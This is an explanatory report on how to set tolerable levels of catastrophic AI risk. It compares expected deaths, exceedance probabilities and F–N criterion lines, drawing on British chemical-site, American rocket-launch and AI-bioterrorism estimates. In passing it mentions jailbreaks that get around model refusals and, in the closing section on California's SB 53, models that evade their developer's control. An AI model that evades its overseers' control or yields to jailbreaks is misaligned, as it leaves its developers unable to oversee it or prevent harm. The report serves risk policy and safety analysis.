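# Expected deaths, tail probabilities and F–N curves as measures of tolerable catastrophic AI risk

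## From a tolerable level of harm to a limit on AI capability

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, must repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. Most use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Under a typical threshold, if a model could give someone with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon, the company must protect the model against theft and block dangerous requests before anyone outside the company can use it.

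Whether the threshold belongs there, or at somewhat less or more help, depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate, not on anything about the model. A *risk threshold* states that tolerance directly, as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a society or company will accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, draws the same distinction between capability thresholds, which identify abilities that matter in some threat scenario, and risk thresholds, which quantify the risk itself.

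The tolerable level is rarely zero. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, points out that danger is usually a by-product of something people want, such as fuel or transport, and that a rule can be too strict as well as too lenient.

### Working backward from harm

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to combine the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator starts with a tolerable level of harm and works backward to a limit on the model's capabilities. The numbers below are invented.

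1. **Choose a limit.** Say that the chance of someone using the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.
2. **Build a risk model.** This is a chain of estimates that runs from what the AI can do to how many people die. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and that without AI practically none of them would succeed.
3. **Find the capability at which the risk crosses the limit.** With ten attempts a year, that happens when the model's help raises each group's chance of success to 1 in 100,000.
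4. **Make that capability the threshold.** The company looks for a test result that indicates this much help, and requires safeguards from that result upward.

The help in step 3 is usually called *uplift*, meaning the increase in people's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI model. The whole procedure is a *backward derivation*.

The toy version doesn't specify whether the limit covers all such attacks or only the ones that AI adds. Koessler and her co-authors give an example of the second kind, a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a given harm. A limit like that needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the baselines in use differ. The limit on capability also depends on safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) says that for any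 tolerated risk and any level of capability, some minimum strength of safeguards keeps the risk within the limit. So a company may still release a model above its capability threshold if the safeguards are strong enough.

Step 2 is the larger worry, because nobody knows how many groups would attempt a mass-casualty attack. If the true number is a hundred rather than ten, the tolerable uplift shrinks by a factor of ten. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range rather than the single limit a decision-maker wants.

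Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled, but capability thresholds are easier to check. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

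Stating a limit is useful even when the numbers are this uncertain, mainly because a company accepts some level of risk each time it picks a capability threshold or a set of safeguards, and outsiders can't see what that level is unless the company states it. Critics can then correct the number if it is bad. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that an explicit limit gives people a reference point, so that they notice when a company weakens its standards.

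### How far companies have got

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored those frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion requires a fully quantitative risk tolerance (their term for a risk threshold), with numbers for both severity and probability. All twelve companies scored 0% on it.

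A company can meet an easier criterion by describing a scenario in words and giving it a numerical probability. The highest score was 10%, which OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Magic received for small steps toward meeting it. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

Some capability thresholds are numerical. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that had justified in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Companies have published step 4 of the backward derivation without steps 1 to 3. They may not simply be reluctant. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could immediately adopt practices such as risk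 committees and auditors from banks and nuclear operators, but that methods for setting and measuring a tolerable AI risk may not exist yet.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June of that year, compares the companies' definitions of serious harm. Anthropic's compliance framework gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident as an example of large-scale harm. xAI uses more than 100 deaths. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no figure for either. The comparison gives no numerical probability for any of these harms, and the closest is xAI's phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial risk".

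California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, similarly defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people in one incident, or to over a billion dollars of damage. British safety regulators also have a criterion built around 50 deaths, but it includes a probability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and leave a safety margin. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they have to estimate how probable and how severe each risk is, and compare the result with tiers fixed beforehand. The Code does not prescribe a unit for those tiers.

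The companies specify a death toll but no probability, and a risk threshold needs both. Adding a probability would produce one particular kind of threshold, a limit on the chance of a very deadly event. The companies have adopted this approach without publishing a case for preferring it to the alternatives.

### Three ways to measure the same harm

The alternatives are easy to confuse. Campos and colleagues recommend expressing risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, which gives an average loss. But their example, a chance below X% of $Y million in damage per year, caps the probability of a loss of a given size.

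For loss of life, the average is *expected deaths*, the sum of each possible death toll times its yearly probability. Engineers also call it potential loss of life (PLL). The other quantity is an *exceedance probability*, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a stated number of people. That number is the *casualty level*.

In the toy derivation above the choice made no difference, because every attack killed exactly 1,000 people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is the same as an average of a tenth of a death per year. It starts to matter when hazards differ in size. Take three invented ones:

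- a hazard that kills one person every year;
- a hazard that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years;
- a hazard that kills one million people once in a million years.

Suppose three hazards each cause one expected death per year: the first kills one person every year, the second has a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a thousand people, and the third has a yearly 1 in a million chance of killing a million. A limit on expected deaths treats them the same, but a limit on exceedance probability, the chance that deaths exceed a given level, can distinguish between them. If the level were 50 deaths and the limit were 1 in 10,000 per year, the first hazard wouldn't count and only the second would break the limit. Raising the level to 10,000 deaths would exclude the second hazard too.

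Engineers show all of this on one graph, the *F–N curve*. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N *or more* people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis is a factor of ten. For rare events, yearly frequency and yearly probability are practically the same number.

Because F covers events that kill N or more people, an event that kills 1,000 people also counts at N = 10 and N = 500. The thousand-death hazard is therefore a horizontal line at F = 1 in 1,000 that runs from N = 1 to N = 1,000 and then drops to zero. The million-death hazard is a horizontal line at F = 1 in 1,000,000 that runs from N = 1 to N = 1,000,000 before it drops. The one-death hazard is a single point at the top left, where N and F are both 1.

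For a society that faces all three, the frequencies add up at each N. The combined curve starts just above 1, falls to just above 1 in 1,000 for tolls from 2 to 1,000, and then drops to 1 in a million for tolls from 1,001 to a million, where it ends. The curve also gives the other two measures. Its height at N = 50 is the exceedance probability for a casualty level of 50. The sum of its heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on is the expected number of deaths, which here is three per year.

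To judge whether the risk shown by an F–N curve is tolerable, a regulator draws a *criterion line* on the same graph, which the curve should not cross. The line usually has the form F = C/N^a, where C is the frequency the regulator tolerates for events with at least one death. The exponent a, called the *slope*, sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths N rises. Some regulators also cut the line off at a maximum death toll or a minimum probability.

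A line with a slope of 1 allows events ten times larger to happen a tenth as often, which the TU Delft textbook calls risk-neutral. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of 2, so it allows them only a hundredth as often. The steeper slope reflects *scale aversion*, which means counting deaths in one large event as worse than the same number of deaths in many small ones. The textbook compares a single explosion that kills 1,000 people with 1,000 separate traffic deaths.

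With C set to 1, the three hazards compare as follows.

| Hazard | Actual frequency per year | Expected deaths per year | Yearly probability of 50 or more deaths | Tolerated frequency, slope 1 | Tolerated frequency, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| One million deaths | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |

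All three hazards have the same expected deaths and just touch the slope-1 line. Under a slope of 2, the thousand-death hazard is a thousand times too frequent and the million-death hazard is a million times too frequent. Which hazard is worst therefore depends on the measure. The million-death hazard is worst by the slope-2 line, the thousand-death hazard is worst by the exceedance probability at 50 deaths, and all three are equal by expected deaths.

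However, expected deaths and the slope-1 line agree here because each hazard has only one possible death toll, and they may not agree otherwise. A curve that ran along the slope-1 line from one death to a million would never cross it, but would still add up to about 14 expected deaths per year.

Real hazards come in many sizes. Most disease outbreaks kill few people, but a handful have killed tens of millions. Modellers often describe this spread with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding n deaths falls as n^(−α). The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a lower α means a fatter tail, with more of the danger in the largest events. When α is 1, events ten times larger are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold band of sizes adds the same amount to expected deaths. When α is 0.5, events ten times larger are about a third as likely, so each band adds roughly three times as much as the one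 below it. If α is 1 or lower, expected deaths are infinite unless the modeller sets a *cap*, the largest death toll that the model allows. World population is an obvious upper bound for the cap.

A power law is a straight line on an F–N graph, and its steepness is the tail index, α. The tail index is easy to confuse with the slope of a criterion line, especially since engineers often write that slope as α too, but it is a property of the hazard, while the slope is chosen by a regulator. If the tail index is smaller than the slope, the hazard's curve falls more slowly than the criterion line and will eventually cross it, however low the curve starts, unless it reaches the cap first.

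### Where the measures part ways

The disagreement between supporters of these measures comes down to four points.

- **The value of scale.** Are a thousand deaths in one event worse than a thousand deaths spread over many? A slope of 2 makes sense only if they are, or if there is some other reason to be stricter about large events.
- **Consistency.** Regulators add risks together, and they also divide a national limit among companies or sites. A rule that gives one verdict on the parts and another on the whole is hard to defend.
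- **Estimation.** With a low tail index, expected deaths depend mostly on events that nobody has ever observed. It isn't obvious that anyone can estimate such an average, or that the other measures escape the problem.
- **The effect on the derived threshold.** All the measures might put the limit on AI capability in about the same place, and then the choice between them would matter little in practice. They might also put it so far apart that a model which passes under one measure would have to stay locked up under another.

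## The case for limiting expected deaths

People who favour a limit on expected deaths think a death is equally bad whether the person dies alone or alongside a thousand others. Someone who lives near a chemical plant and has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there is in the same danger whether the accident would kill only her or her whole town. Expected deaths are the sum of everyone's individual chances of dying, so the measure counts her risk the same in both cases. If 10,000 people each face that chance, the plant causes 0.1 expected deaths per year.

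On this view, scale aversion leads to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two projects. The first would prevent ten deaths per decade in accidents that kill one person at a time. The second would make a rare disaster less likely, preventing four deaths per decade on average. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents may well choose the second, and on average six more people would then die each decade.

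Expected deaths are also easy to add. If one site causes 0.02 expected deaths per year and another causes 0.03, together they cause 0.05. This holds even if an explosion at one can set off the other, as long as the analyst counts each death only once. A government that will tolerate one expected death per year from twenty sites can likewise divide that limit and allow each site 0.05.

Measures that give large accidents extra weight don't divide as neatly. In *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (2009), Kevin O'Donnell of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, listed the pros and cons of several measures for planning decisions near hazardous sites. He warned that weighted measures could lead to inconsistent decisions if operators use "salami slicing", dividing a hazard into slices that each look small enough to pass.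 Evans and Verlander proved in 1997 that criterion lines have their own consistency problem.

Finally, expected deaths can be weighed directly against benefits, as people who debate AI risk on online forums often do. One suggested that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new generation of model would be acceptable given the benefits of AI. Another multiplied that chance by eight billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths, and called the proposal wild. A third replied that the benefits might include protection against other catastrophes, which would save a very large number of lives in expectation. The 800,000 figure puts the harm in the same unit as that benefit, so the two sides can say which number they disagree about, although it doesn't settle the argument and leaves out every disaster short of extinction.

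### Britain's move to potential loss of life

HSE made this choice in its advice to inspectors of major chemical sites. These sites fall under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, which require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Inspectors had two software tools that roughly estimated the danger to groups of people around a site. Each calculated potential loss of life (expected deaths) and a "risk integral" that gave large accidents extra weight.

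HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37) told inspectors to prefer potential loss of life as a measure, on the grounds that recent research had questioned the use of explicit mathematical scale aversion.

The research O'Donnell describes includes a literature review that found little evidence that society objects to multiple deaths as such. The review did find that people react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that seem to warn of future dangers, or that they can blame on a company or the government. A second study, by the consultancy ERM, found some support for considering scale in the final decision, but concluded that most opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

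HSE removed scale aversion from the measurement but left it to inspectors' judgement. Its companion document, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, told them to give more weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

HSE then used the measurement in a cost test. Under the ALARP duty, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE had inspectors divide the cost of the measure by the number of deaths it would prevent and compare the result with the official value of preventing one death, which was about £1.65 million in 2008.

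A hypothetical measure that costs £1 million and cuts expected deaths by 0.01 per year for 25 years would prevent a quarter of an expected death. That is £4 million per death, about 2.4 times the official value of preventing one. At a site where the risk was already close to negligible, HSE might have let the operator refuse the measure, because the guidance set the cut-off there at a ratio of 1 or perhaps 2. At a site where the risk was almost intolerable, the cut-off was at least 10, so the operator would have had to pay for it.

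Expected deaths can also be mapped. O'Donnell shows a map from HSE's planning trials that divides the land around a site into one-hectare squares and gives the expected deaths per year in each. A square with more than 0.01 was a poor place for further building.

### Turning a criterion line into one number

To set a limit on expected deaths, HSE started with a criterion from its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE assumed that this was one point on a criterion line with a slope of 1, and calculated that the line was equivalent to a potential loss of life of 75,000.

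The guidance gives no unit for the 75,000 figure. It makes sense as deaths per million years, since 75,000 deaths per year around one chemical site would be absurd, and readers can check this from the line itself.

1. **Find the line.** A slope-1 line has the form F = C/N. It passes through 1 in 5,000 at N = 50, so C is 50/5,000, or 0.01.
2. **Add up its heights.** The expected deaths for a site whose F–N curve runs exactly along the line are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), continued up to the largest possible accident.
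3. **Stop at 1,000 deaths.** The sum in brackets is then about 7.49, which gives 0.075 expected deaths per year, or 75,000 per million years.

Step 3 is an inference, because HSE did not state the largest accident it had assumed. The answer depends on the size of that accident, as the table shows.

| Largest accident assumed | Expected deaths per year along the line |
|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 0.029 |
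| 100 deaths | 0.052 |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.075 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.144 |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.234 |

Each tenfold increase in the death toll of the largest accident adds about 0.023 to expected deaths. The number of people living nearby limits how many a chemical plant accident can kill, but a pandemic can spread far beyond where it starts.

HSE seems to have changed its assumption about the largest possible accident partway through. It put the boundary below which risks are "broadly acceptable" a hundred times lower than the intolerable line, which should give 750 per million years. The guidance has 520, which is the result for the lower line if the largest accident kills 100 people instead of 1,000. On the older risk integral, the two boundaries are 500,000 and 2,000, a ratio of 250, so a measure that gives extra weight to large accidents appears to be even more sensitive to this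 assumption.

Converting the criterion line to a single number also loosens the limit on the large accidents that worry people most. The line limits the frequency of accidents of every size, while the single number limits only total expected deaths. A site whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people could have that accident once in about 13,000 years and still meet the limit of 0.075 expected deaths per year. The line would have allowed it only once in 100,000 years. Someone who thinks all deaths count equally won't mind, because the site has used its whole allowance on one kind of accident and has none left for the others.

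HSE never treated the figure as a hard legal limit. It told inspectors to read the results as indications, and its policy was not to enforce risk reductions justified only by the danger to groups. It has since withdrawn both guidance documents, but *Expert guidance on risk management* still lists HSE's general principles for ALARP and cost-benefit analysis.

The closest thing to a successor is a guideline that regulators and companies have been writing together since 2021 through the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF). *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) outlines its method. An operator first uses an F–N curve to judge whether the total risk to groups is tolerable. The operator then uses expected deaths to value the benefit of further safety measures, and applies an "aversion disproportion factor". According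 to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, the forum planned to publish the guideline later in 2026, after a consultation. If the final version keeps this method, British operators will use expected deaths to decide how to spend money on safety, but not to decide whether a site is safe enough to run.

### The American limit on rocket launches

The United States uses an expected-harm limit for that second purpose. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), a launch may go ahead only if it would cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public, or one per 10,000 launches. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths.

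The history of the limit illustrates why additivity matters. Before 2016 the FAA had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and distant blast damage, each set at 30 expected casualties per million launches. A rocket that scored 31 for debris and zero for the other two would fail, while one that scored 29 for each, and so was almost three times as dangerous, would pass. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million on the total.

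It also decided to round the total to one significant figure, because the calculations are too uncertain to justify more precision. A launch with 149 expected casualties per million therefore passes, because its total rounds down to the limit.

The safety record is weak evidence of whether such calculations are right. The US Air Force had made over 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 per hazard before it concluded that the limit could safely be relaxed. Even if every launch had been at the limit for all three hazards, the expected total would have been less than half a casualty. One would therefore expect a clean record whether the estimates were correct or several times too low.

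The limit applies to each launch, so total expected casualties rise with the number of launches. A thousand launches per year at the limit would add up to 0.1 expected casualties per year. Similarly, an AI company that set a limit for each new model would have to lower that limit as it released more models per year to keep the yearly total constant.

The FAA supplements its limit on average casualties with two other rules. No individual member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty from a launch. To protect against "high consequence events", an operator must also be able to abort the flight, or show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened, or prove that the rocket is reliable enough. The second option doesn't weight casualties by the probability of the failure, whereas a limit on expected casualties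 does.

This extra rule is now under review. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that the FAA's November proposals, open for comment until December 9, would change how operators show that they have protected the public from events with multiple casualties. A broader overhaul of licensing will follow in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

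### Expected deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism

The fullest attempt to express an AI risk in expected deaths is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Righetti examines what a capability test result implies about how many people might die in epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups.

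His model has six parameters:

- the number of people in each of three groups (biology PhDs with laboratory experience, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else he considers);
- the share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory;
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year;
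- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths;
- the number of deaths if it does, which he puts at 2.5 million on average.

The first three give the number of people who could carry out an attack. The next two turn that number into a yearly probability of an epidemic, and the last turns the probability into expected deaths.

Righetti uses two capability thresholds to account for AI. A model crosses the first, "AI Lab Coach", if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. It crosses the second, "AI Ops Coach", if a panel of security experts rates the attack plans that graduates write with its help as "satisfactory". Righetti estimates what would happen if a model crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The table gives the inputs that change.

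| Group | Size | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try each year, per million capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 (no change) |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because the PhDs account for most of the risk without AI and the model just doubles their ability. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 per year.

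These changes have a much larger effect together than separately. If only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rose to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000. If only their willingness to try rose to one in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. So if people become more willing to try something once an AI makes it easier, a company that derives a capability threshold from laboratory results alone could set it far too high.

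Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million per life, or about $100 billion per year. A company can then compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. A safeguard that removed half of the added risk would be worth around $50 billion per year, far more than most safeguards are likely to cost. Righetti also uses the figures to argue against overreaction, writing that tens of thousands of deaths per year are grave but that governments should weigh them against other public health priorities.

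Forum writers have made a similar comparison. One guessed that releasing a model that significantly helps amateurs, in a form anyone could download and modify, would cause about 100,000 expected deaths per year. Another calculated that this would add about 4% to the expected toll of epidemics, which is roughly 2.4 million deaths a year if the average since 1900 is scaled to today's population. Righetti's figure of 12,000 would add 0.5%.

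He is less convincing when he says that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". His summary gives the financial threshold as $100 billion, but the definition he quotes later in the report says "hundreds of billions of dollars". His $100 billion is at the bottom of that range at best, and it is a value placed on lives rather than economic damage. The larger problem is that the other part of the definition, thousands of people killed or gravely injured, describes the size of a harm, whereas 12,000 expected deaths is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions die. An epidemic of the kind he models would count as severe harm whether its yearly chance was 1% or 0.001%, so the comparison also needs a tolerable probability.

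Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% per year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti says this mostly matches his own view. However, the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which weakens this support, and their estimates imply a smaller effect from AI than his do. The gap between their two medians is 6,000 deaths, worth about $50 billion, and among the subject experts alone it is only 2,000 (from 5,000 to 7,000). Subtracting medians is crude, but a company with a limit of 10,000 added deaths per year would hold back an AI model if it used Righetti's numbers and release it if it used his reviewers'.

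A limit also has to specify which estimate it applies to. Righetti ran the model many times with different inputs, and his figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. Expected deaths are a mean, which is higher here because a few runs are much worse than the rest. Multiplying his 1.05% chance by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000.

The estimate of 14,000 has a range of 1,200 to 305,000. The reviewers' ranges typically spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths. The estimates became less certain at each step from the AI model to the death toll. A limit on probability can partly avoid the last step, from the chance of an epidemic to the number of deaths.

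## The case for limiting the probability of a mass-casualty event

A limit on exceedance probability requires estimating only the chance that an event reaches a chosen casualty level, say 100,000 deaths. The estimate doesn't depend on how far the death toll might exceed that level.

Supporters of this kind of limit see a catastrophe as different in kind from many ordinary deaths on the same day. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) makes a version of this argument. It says that an activity can pose a low average risk to each person and still be unacceptable, judging by how the public and politicians respond to events such as railway disasters. Navaie (2026) makes a related argument about AI in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which is that if rare failures cause most of the harm, an average is the wrong measure and researchers should try to bound the worst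 outcomes instead.

Limiting the probability of a mass-casualty event also has practical advantages. Whether an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 is a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster can answer it directly and anyone can check afterwards whether it did, whereas nobody can check an expected death toll against a single year's deaths.

The limit also doesn't depend on guesses about the very worst cases. Suppose the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3% per year, and death tolls above that level follow a power law, capped at the world population of eight billion. Changing the power law's tail index can greatly change expected deaths, but the chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths stays at 0.3%.

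| Tail index | Average deaths once past the level | Expected deaths per year | Yearly probability of more than 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.2 million | 3,700 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 56 million | 170,000 | 0.3% |

Experts could argue for years about the tail index, which a regulator must settle before limiting expected deaths but not before limiting the exceedance probability.

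### Fifty deaths and Canvey Island

HSE's 2001 criterion treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. A town beside a site exactly at this limit would have about a 1% chance of such an accident in 50 years.

The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE assesses as a whole. That could be all the chemical units one company runs on one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE particularly has in mind cases where society has some choice about accepting the hazard, as when a company wants to keep operating a chemical works next to a housing estate.

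HSE based the number on a precedent, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, rather than on a theory of how bad 50 deaths are. Analysts estimated the risk of a major accident to people living nearby, public inquiries examined the estimates, and Parliament discussed them. After some improvements to the installations, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. Unlike most numerical limits, the criterion therefore reflects what elected politicians accepted when they had a risk estimate in front of them.

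HSE's two accounts of the Canvey precedent don't match. The 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) describes how the advisory committee used the second Canvey report to set the just-tolerable risk at 1 in 5,000 per year for *500* deaths. The committee drew a line with a slope of 1 through that point, which allows an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years. The 2001 criterion is ten times stricter, and HSE doesn't mention any change in its paragraphs on it. HSE may have tightened the limit on purpose, but Canvey is still uncertain by a factor of ten as evidence of how much risk society tolerates.

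HSE was modest about the criterion. It called its numerical criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warned that this one applies directly only to major industrial installations. It might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. (HSE's inspectors later turned to potential loss of life for judging safety measures.)

An AI model surely differs more from a chemical works than a dam does. As with a chemical works, though, society could decline the hazard, because releasing a model is a choice. But the Canvey decision was about the danger to one community. The advisory committee tried to scale it up to the whole country by multiplying the risk per tonne of dangerous cargo at Canvey by the tonnage handled in Britain, but it could not decide whether the result, or any other level, was intolerable for the nation. For a model that people all over the world can use,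 it isn't clear what would take the place of tonnes.

### Asking forecasters about AI and epidemics

AI regulators could copy the form of Britain's criterion, but it provides no figure for either the tolerable or the actual risk from AI. Researchers have asked people to estimate the actual risk.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. (Righetti also built the expected-deaths model.) Participants then answered again assuming that AI had reached various abilities, with and without safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives these medians for the experts.

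| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). Companies that sell synthetic DNA would also be legally required to screen customers and orders.

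A regulator who tolerated 0.5% per year could apply the limit using the table. AI that can teach half of non-experts to make influenza would exceed the limit without the safeguards and meet it with them, and nobody would have to say whether the epidemic might kill 200,000 people or 200 million. But an AI company couldn't meet the limit by itself, because only governments can require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

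These medians may not represent expert opinion. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that only 3% of the about 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People who give that much time to a survey on AI and bioweapons may well be more worried than their colleagues.

The experts also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast was true before the survey came out.

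In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to a new panel of 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. The median was again 0.3%, rather than the figure of about 1.5% that one might have expected, even though the new definition also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who imagine an impressive test result overrate what will follow from it.

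An experiment central to the second survey supports the same conclusion. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, and the difference was not statistically significant. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

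Those AI models are now well behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence of how much help a novice could get today. The survey's forecasts for hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models should stay useful for longer. The median forecast probability of an outbreak was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

These answers let a regulator work backward from a tolerated risk to a capability threshold with hardly any modelling. A regulator who tolerates an annual probability of 0.7% would set the threshold at 25% of novices succeeding with AI in a trial. Tolerating 0.5% would lower the threshold to about 15%, assuming that risk rises in a straight line between the two points. Because the forecasts rise slowly with laboratory success, a small change in the tolerated probability moves the threshold a long way.

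The forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. In the first round, a quarter of them put the probability of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the limit were 0.1% per year, the low estimates would be a twentieth of the limit or less, and the high ones ten times the limit or more. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best ended up at 0.10%, equal to that limit, though skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics. It is easier to ask forecasters for a probability than for an average death toll, but their answers are still largely guesswork.

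### Casualty levels without probabilities

American legislators have set casualty thresholds for AI but not the probabilities needed to turn them into limits. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured in one incident is a "catastrophic risk" only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

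That definition determines which dangers a company must write about. A large developer chooses its own thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it must publish them, explain its safeguards, and report safety incidents to the state.

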